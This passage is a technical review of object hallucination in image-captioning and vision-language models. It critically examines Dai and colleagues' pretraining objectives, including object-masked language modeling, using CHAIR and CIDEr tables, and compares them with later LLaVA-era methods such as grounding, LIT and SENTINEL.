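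$$L_{\text{ITC}} = -\log\frac{\exp(I\cdot T^{+}/\beta)}{\sum_{T}\exp(I\cdot T/\beta)}$$

where I is the image's vector, T⁺ is the vector of its own text, the sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and β controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest competitors. A matching term does the same for each text against all the images. Dai and colleagues also tried a token-level version, which compares individual words with individual patches.

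In image-text matching (ITM), the model decides whether a text belongs to an image. The wrong texts are ordinarily chosen at random. Hard negatives are wrong texts with high contrastive similarity scores to the image, so the model has to reject descriptions that almost fit.

Image-conditioned language modeling (LM) is the same word-by-word task as ordinary caption finetuning, but with different data. With I for the image and y_t for the word at position t, the loss is

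$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I)$$

One source of texts was CC3M, a collection of 3 million image-text pairs, and the other was the captions in Visual Genome.

| Added pretraining | Data | CIDEr, COCO | CHAIR_s, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps | CHAIR_i, NoCaps | CHAIR_s, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 120.7 | 11.6% | 59.8 | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| ITC | CC3M | 120.5 | 11.7% | 59.9 | 24.4% | 33.8% |
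| Token-level ITC | CC3M | 121.2 | 11.3% | 60.5 | 23.8% | 32.9% |
| Token-level ITC + ITM | CC3M | 121.0 | 11.5% | 60.2 | 23.9% | 33.1% |
| Token-level ITC + hard ITM | CC3M | 120.9 | 11.7% | 59.9 | 24.2% | 33.3% |
| LM | Visual Genome | 120.3 | 9.8% | 62.8 | 9.0% | 13.9% |
| LM | CC3M | 122.3 | 10.9% | 92.1 | 8.3% | 14.5% |

The matching objectives barely affected hallucination. Dai and colleagues suggest that ordinary contrastive learning improves the model's understanding of the whole image but not of single objects, and they see the token-level version's small gain as support. That gain is 0.3 points on COCO, less than half a standard error, so it may be chance.

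Another, simpler explanation for the weak result is that the image encoder came from CLIP, which had already had contrastive training on 400 million image-text pairs, so another 3 million added less than 1%. The experiment shows that a little extra contrastive training doesn't help an encoder that has already had a lot of it. That is much narrower than the paper's claim that such objectives do not reduce hallucination.

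### Why did language modeling help so much?

Language modeling lowered CHAIR_s on NoCaps by about 19 points with either dataset, the largest effect in the paper. The data alone can't explain this, since contrastive training on the same CC3M pairs produced no improvement.

Part of the reason must be the poor starting point. BERT had never received images before, so without this pretraining it had to learn to use CLIP's vectors from the 82,000 COCO images alone. The resulting model hallucinated in a third of its out-of-domain captions, while BLIP and OFA did so in about a tenth before SCST. Language modeling therefore mostly corrected a weakness that fully pretrained models of the time didn't have.

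The two datasets seem to have helped in different ways. CC3M raised CIDEr on NoCaps from 59.8 to 92.1, so the captions became much closer to what people write. Dai and colleagues compare CC3M's effect to that of large-scale data augmentation. Visual Genome raised CIDEr by only 3 points but reduced hallucination about as much as CC3M did.

The paper gives two reasons for the Visual Genome result. The first is that the model learns single details from Visual Genome, whose captions are short and describe one detail each, before it learns whole scenes from COCO. For a photograph of a marina, Visual Genome has "A dock in a city" and "The water is calm", while a COCO caption reads "Several boats docked at a floating dock at a marina". The second reason is that training on short captions makes the model's own captions more cautious. After pretraining on Visual Genome, it named 0.08 fewer objects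 per caption on COCO and 0.24 fewer on NoCaps. In one example, it described a printer as "A large black machine", where the model without this pretraining had mentioned a pair of scissors.

Dai and colleagues call the model only "slightly more cautious", but it names 24 fewer objects per 100 captions, which is a lot when the whole fall in CHAIR_s is about 20 captions per 100. If the missing objects would have been false at the usual rate of 24%, leaving them out would account for at most 6 of the 20 points, but if nearly all of them would have been false, it could account for the entire fall. The paper doesn't report which objects disappeared, so its figures can't separate better recognition from leaving out doubtful objects. The two CHAIR scores are consistent with omission playing some role, because CC3M did slightly better per object and Visual Genome slightly better per caption, as one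 would expect if the Visual Genome model named fewer things.

Another reason to doubt the COCO result is that some of the test images may have been in the pretraining data. The October 2022 preprint states that Visual Genome has 10K images and that half of them overlap with COCO, but the published version leaves out the remark about overlap. The preprint doesn't mention removing any COCO test images from the pretraining data. If some were there, the model had already learned from descriptions of pictures it was later tested on, which could explain why Visual Genome did better than the much larger CC3M on COCO (9.8% against 10.9%). This doesn't affect NoCaps, whose images come from elsewhere. The 10K figure is also wrong, since the Visual Genome paper by Krishna and colleagues reports over 108,000 images.

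### Encoders in later models

The encoder also mattered in experiments with large vision-language models. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and measured its accuracy on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is in an image. The model scored 84.2% with its usual CLIP ViT-L/14, 82.2% with the smaller ViT-B/16 and 86.4% with SigLIP-SO400M, a stronger encoder. Shrinking the input images to 112 by 112 pixels had a much larger effect than either swap, lowering accuracy to 75.1%. The two CLIP encoders ranked in the same order in 2022, but in both studies they differ in patch width as well as size.

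Higher resolution seems to help a little. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of original and edited images and required a correct answer about both. With a higher-resolution CLIP, two versions of LLaVA gained about 3 points on pairs that test confusion between similar-looking objects, and 1 to 2 points on pairs that involve objects which usually appear together. Judging from the published percentages, the first group has only 174 pairs, so 3 points is about five pairs.

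The same study found a much larger gain between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, from 47.7% to 71.8% on similar-looking objects. The newer model has both higher-resolution input and better instruction data, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Enlarging LLaVA-1.6's language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters did not improve the score on these pairs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test of encoder types in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*. They tested six encoders in a LLaVA-style model, keeping the image size and the number of output vectors the same. They gave the model a true caption and a version with one mistake added by GPT-4o-mini, and counted how often it assigned the false caption a higher probability. The mistakes covered ten categories.

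| Encoder | False object | Colour | Counting | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.04% | 4.39% | 7.25% | 9.43% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.21% | 1.67% | 3.76% | 8.36% |
| DINOv2 | 2.81% | 1.11% | 4.16% | 14.29% |
| EVA-02 | 3.47% | 1.98% | 5.50% | 10.24% |
| SAM | 4.47% | 3.03% | 4.97% | 16.17% |
| Vary | 4.96% | 11.50% | 5.64% | 8.36% |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, nearly matched the patch-based CLIP on false objects and made fewer errors about colour and number. It was also close on POPE, with 86.6% accuracy against CLIP's 87.7%. This suggests that convolution itself did not cause the gap in the 2022 comparison. It doesn't overturn that comparison, because ConvNeXt is a newer design than CLIP's convolutional encoders and was trained differently.

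Combining encoders helped too. Adding the outputs of CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02 and SAM raised POPE accuracy to 89.6%, while adding all six gave 89.0%. The method Wang and colleagues propose, which weights the encoders according to the image, scored 89.5% on this test, no better than the simple sum of four.

### Does the fault lie in the encoder or the language model?

Errors in a caption could come from an encoder that misses or misreads an object, or from a language model that fails to use the encoder's output. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the parts of LLaVA separately. The 7-billion-parameter language model answered 100% of the random POPE questions correctly when given a written list of the objects in the image, compared with 87.4% when given the image itself. CLIP alone was right 83.3%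 of the time when choosing between a sentence about an object in the image and one about an absent object. They conclude that the visual side is the main source of error.

The first test is easy because the model only has to check whether a word is on a list. The second may underestimate the encoder, because CLIP's matching score reduces the image to a single vector, while LLaVA receives a vector for every patch. LLaVA did better than CLIP alone, even though it uses CLIP as its image encoder.

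*NoLan* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On POPE questions where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, it found that the vision encoder could still detect with high accuracy whether the object was there. In those cases the model failed to use information that the encoder had captured.

Jing and colleagues also looked at the projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into input for the language model. It lost little information, as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, fell only from 72.0% to 70.8%. But its output had almost no similarity to the vectors of matching captions. Adding a separate contrastive training stage to bring the two closer raised accuracy on the random POPE questions from 87.4% to 88.6% and lowered it on the misleading ones from 85.1% to 84.6%. As in 2022, training the model to match images with texts did little to stop it from naming absent objects.

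Training aimed at visual mistakes has worked better. Xu and colleagues made tiny changes to images until LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, then trained it to tell the altered images from the originals. POPE accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. The same procedure with false captions written by GPT-5.5 reached only 84.9%. This supports a visual cause, at least for short yes-or-no answers. But the altered images, unlike the captions, came from attacks on LLaVA-1.5 itself, so they may have helped more simply because they better matched its weaknesses.

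## How does object-masked language modeling work, and how much does it help?

To reduce hallucination, Dai and colleagues proposed object-masked language modeling (ObjMLM), a training objective that hides the names of objects in a caption and trains the model to fill them in. Adding it to pretraining cut the share of captions with a false object by 17.4% in the best of four comparisons and by about 6% to 10% in the other three. Only the largest reduction is clearly bigger than chance, and some of the improvement may come from the model naming fewer objects.

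### Ordinary masked language modeling

In masked language modeling, a program hides some of the words in a text, usually a random 15%, and the model predicts them from the rest. Researchers trained BERT this way. When the text is a caption, the model also receives the image. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language*, give the example "A ___ is eating the carrot". "Rabbit" is a likely guess from the text alone, but the picture shows a tiger.

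They found that random masking wastes much of the training. Captions are short, and in the data for LXMERT, an early vision-language model, 36% of the sentences had no hidden word. Of the hidden words, 45% to 50% were punctuation or common words such as "a" and "the". LXMERT hardly needed the image to guess these. The right answer was among its top five guesses 96% of the time without the image and 98% with it. For all other words, the image raised this figure from 56% to 76%.

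### Hiding only the objects

ObjMLM masks the object names in a caption instead of random words. It replaces every word or phrase that exactly matches an entry in the COCO or NoCaps category lists with a single mask token, so "A dog sleeps on a bench next to a cell phone" becomes "A ___ sleeps on a ___ next to a ___". The word "sleeps" suggests that the first blank is a person or an animal, but the model needs the picture to choose between a dog and a cat, and the text gives almost no clue to the third blank.

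Dai and colleagues describe the objective in words and print no formula. A reconstruction would be

$$L_{\text{ObjMLM}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(o_k \mid \tilde{y}, I)$$

where I is the image, ỹ is the caption with its blanks, and o_1 to o_K are the hidden names. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "bench" 0.5 and "cell phone" 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.41, and two-thirds of it comes from the phone. Training adds this to the ordinary language-modeling loss, so the model practises both writing captions and filling in blanks:

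$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{ObjMLM}}$$

The program matches words against a list without checking the image. It would hide "orange" in "an orange face" because oranges are a COCO category. The problem is worse when a caption names something the picture doesn't show, which can easily happen with text from the web. ObjMLM then trains the model to name an absent object because the other words suggest it, which is the behavior it is meant to prevent.

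### Where the 17.4% comes from

Dai and colleagues added ObjMLM to language-model pretraining on Visual Genome and on CC3M, then finetuned on COCO as before. The last row gives BLIP Large for comparison.

| Pretraining | CIDEr, COCO | CHAIR_i, COCO | CHAIR_s, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps | CHAIR_i, NoCaps | CHAIR_s, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome, LM | 120.3 | 5.5% | 9.8% | 62.8 | 9.0% | 13.9% |
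| Visual Genome, LM + ObjMLM | 121.9 | 5.3% | 9.2% | 63.8 | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| CC3M, LM | 122.3 | 6.0% | 10.9% | 92.1 | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| CC3M, LM + ObjMLM | 124.5 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 94.0 | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| CC3M, LM + ObjMLM + token-level ITC | 125.1 | 4.9% | 8.8% | 94.5 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| BLIP Large | 136.7 | 4.7% | 8.8% | 115.3 | 6.4% | 10.5% |

With pretraining on CC3M, object-masked language modeling reduced CHAIR_s on COCO from 10.9% to 9.0%, a relative fall of 17.4%. The relative fall on NoCaps was 9.7%. With pretraining on Visual Genome instead, it was about 6% on both test sets. The abstract of the October 2022 preprint correctly gives the reduction as "up to 17.4%", but its list of contributions omits the "up to".

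By the same rough estimate used for the earlier tables, the headline gap is about three standard errors. The other three gaps are about one standard error or less, if 1,000 of the NoCaps images were out-of-domain. All four gaps are in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence. But the estimate covers only chance variation from the choice of test images. It leaves out variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

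CC3M also had more room to improve on COCO, where it started worse than Visual Genome. With ObjMLM, the results for the two datasets are nearly equal, at 9.0% and 9.2% on COCO and 13.1% each on NoCaps.

Dai and colleagues' best model adds token-level contrastive training to object-masked language modeling, and they describe it as comparable to the leading models of the time. That is true on COCO, where it ties with BLIP Large on CHAIR_s, but BLIP Large is ahead on all three measures on NoCaps. BLIP had far more pretraining data only if we exclude the data used to train the combined model's CLIP encoder.

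### Was it the choice of words?

The table compares ObjMLM only with no masking, so we can't tell from the scores whether hiding object names works better than hiding other words. A fair control would hide the same number of words as ObjMLM but choose them at random. Ordinary masking at 15% would hide too few. In the caption about the dog, it would hide fewer than two of the eleven words on average, while ObjMLM hides four.

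Bitton and colleagues had run a control of this kind in 2021, using questions about images, not captions. Hiding one random word per caption worked better than hiding 15% of words at random, and hiding one object word worked better still, so both the number and the choice of words mattered. On NLVR2, a test of whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, the gain from hiding objects fell from 4 points with a tenth of the pretraining data to about 1 point with all of it.

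However, *Global and Local Semantic Completion Learning for Vision-Language Pre-training* (2023) found that hiding only nouns and verbs gave worse results than hiding words at random, though it used a different completion task.

### Did the model just name fewer objects?

CIDEr rose in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. A model that just left objects out would probably score lower on CIDEr, so the rise is evidence that omission doesn't fully explain the drop in hallucination. But the paper doesn't report coverage, the share of an image's objects that the caption mentions. It gives the change in objects per caption for Visual Genome pretraining but not for ObjMLM.

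The two CHAIR scores allow a rough estimate of how ObjMLM changed the number of objects named per caption. CHAIR_s divided by CHAIR_i equals the average number of objects per caption divided by the average number of false objects per faulty caption. If the average number of false objects per faulty caption stayed the same, adding ObjMLM to CC3M pretraining made the model name about 6% fewer objects per caption on NoCaps and 3% fewer on COCO. Rounding in the published scores could shift either figure by two or three percentage points.

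On NoCaps, this would explain more than half of the 9.7% fall in CHAIR_s, since the error rate per object fell by only 3.6%. On COCO the improvement looks more genuine, because the error rate per object fell by 15%.

Another weakness is that ObjMLM masks words from the same lists that CHAIR uses for scoring. The model is trained more heavily on the words in the test, and might have improved much less on objects outside those lists. One could check this by leaving half of the categories out of the masking and measuring whether the model hallucinates the omitted ones less often too.

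The paper has no human ratings, which would also have helped. Its appendix shows some remaining errors. The model with ObjMLM described a muffin with a red spread as "A cup of coffee with a cranberry sauce on it", while a version pretrained on Visual Genome wrote the safer "A pastry on a table". The model with ObjMLM described a stadium scoreboard correctly, while the Visual Genome version wrote "a couple of televisions that are on a wall".

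### The explanation in the paper

According to Dai and colleagues, models often hallucinate when they describe how objects are arranged in space, and ObjMLM helps them recognize the objects in such descriptions. In an appendix example consistent with this, the Visual Genome version described a backpack as "on a bed", while the model with ObjMLM described it as "on a white surface".

The paper doesn't test the explanation. If the explanation is right, false objects should become rarer mainly after phrases such as "on top of" and "next to". A second test could use a measure from Bitton and colleagues, who compared a model's loss on a hidden word with and without the image. For "A person performs a stunt jump on a ___", LXMERT's loss on "motorcycle" was 0.25 with the image and 3.96 without it. If ObjMLM makes a model rely more on the image, this gap should widen.

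Bitton and colleagues provide some indirect support for masking objects. They gave models an image and the prompt "A photo of a ___". Objects in the image made up 10% of the published LXMERT's top five guesses. The share was 18% for a version trained mostly to predict hidden content words, although its training used half the data.

### Does linking words to image regions reduce hallucination?

ObjMLM is based on the idea that a model will invent fewer objects if training ties object words more closely to what is in the image. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested a more explicit form of this idea by training models with and without two "grounding" objectives. In one, the model reads a description and gives the coordinates of a box around the matching region, or is given the box and describes the region.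 In the other, it writes captions with box coordinates for every object it mentions.

The researchers paired the same CLIP encoder with each of three language models and tested the resulting models on COCO and Objects365, which has 365 object classes. To handle the larger number of classes, they replaced CHAIR's exact word matching with a comparison of meanings. The table shows CHAIR_i without grounding and with both objectives.

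| Language model | Short captions, COCO | Short captions, Objects365 | Long captions, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% → 3.6% | 14.5% → 12.5% | 30.8% → 26.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.3% → 3.7% | 13.0% → 12.3% | 27.2% → 27.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% → 3.6% | 12.4% → 12.6% | 26.1% → 26.1% |

Geigle and colleagues conclude that grounding has little to no effect on hallucination. The models learned to locate objects, placing the box acceptably for 72% to 74% of the descriptions in a standard test, but one model still described a nonexistent woman in a painting and drew a box around her.

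Llama-3 is an exception that they don't discuss. Its hallucination rate on Objects365 fell by about 14% for both short and long captions, with little change in coverage. The other two models showed no similar drop, so this may be chance. A study that tested only Llama-3 could have reported a 14% reduction, close to the 17.4% for ObjMLM, which Dai and colleagues tested with only one text generator.

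The experiment by Geigle and colleagues is some evidence against the general idea behind ObjMLM, but it did not test ObjMLM itself, which uses no bounding boxes, trains the model to recover masked words, and is applied before finetuning. They also trained on less data than most developers use, and they acknowledge that grounding might help at a larger scale.

### Later training methods

Nobody seems to have tested ObjMLM directly since the paper came out. A brief search for the name found only the paper, copies of it and summaries. Researchers have instead developed other training methods for large vision-language models, usually testing them on LLaVA-1.5. These models write longer captions, so the scores below are not comparable with those from 2022.

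The method closest to ObjMLM is LIT, from *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025). In visual instruction tuning, a model normally learns to predict only the answer to a question about an image. LIT also trains it to predict the question, which gives it more text to connect with the image. LIT lowered CHAIR_s from 48.6% to 46.2% and CHAIR_i from 13.4% to 11.8%, relative reductions of 5% and 12%.

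Unlike ObjMLM, SENTINEL checks the objects a model mentions against the image. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the model write several candidates for each sentence of a description, then used two object detectors to look for every object mentioned. They trained the model to favour sentences whose objects both detectors found over sentences with an object that neither found. Training on 8,600 such pairs cut the share of responses with a hallucination from 52.7% to 4.3% on the Object HalBench test, and the CHAIR score from 8.4 to 2.9 on AMBER, another benchmark.

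Accuracy on general visual questions barely changed (78.5% before, 78.4% after), so the model did not lose its other abilities. But the main results leave out coverage, so readers cannot tell how much the model stopped mentioning.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) shows why coverage matters. Its method trains selected parts of the model further and adds a control that operates while the model writes. On 400 COCO images, CHAIR_s fell from 37% to 23%, but the share of real objects mentioned in the captions also fell, from 78% to 70%.

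*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) also reports this share alongside CHAIR. But like the 2022 study, it relies on single training runs, and it gives the cost of training as the reason.
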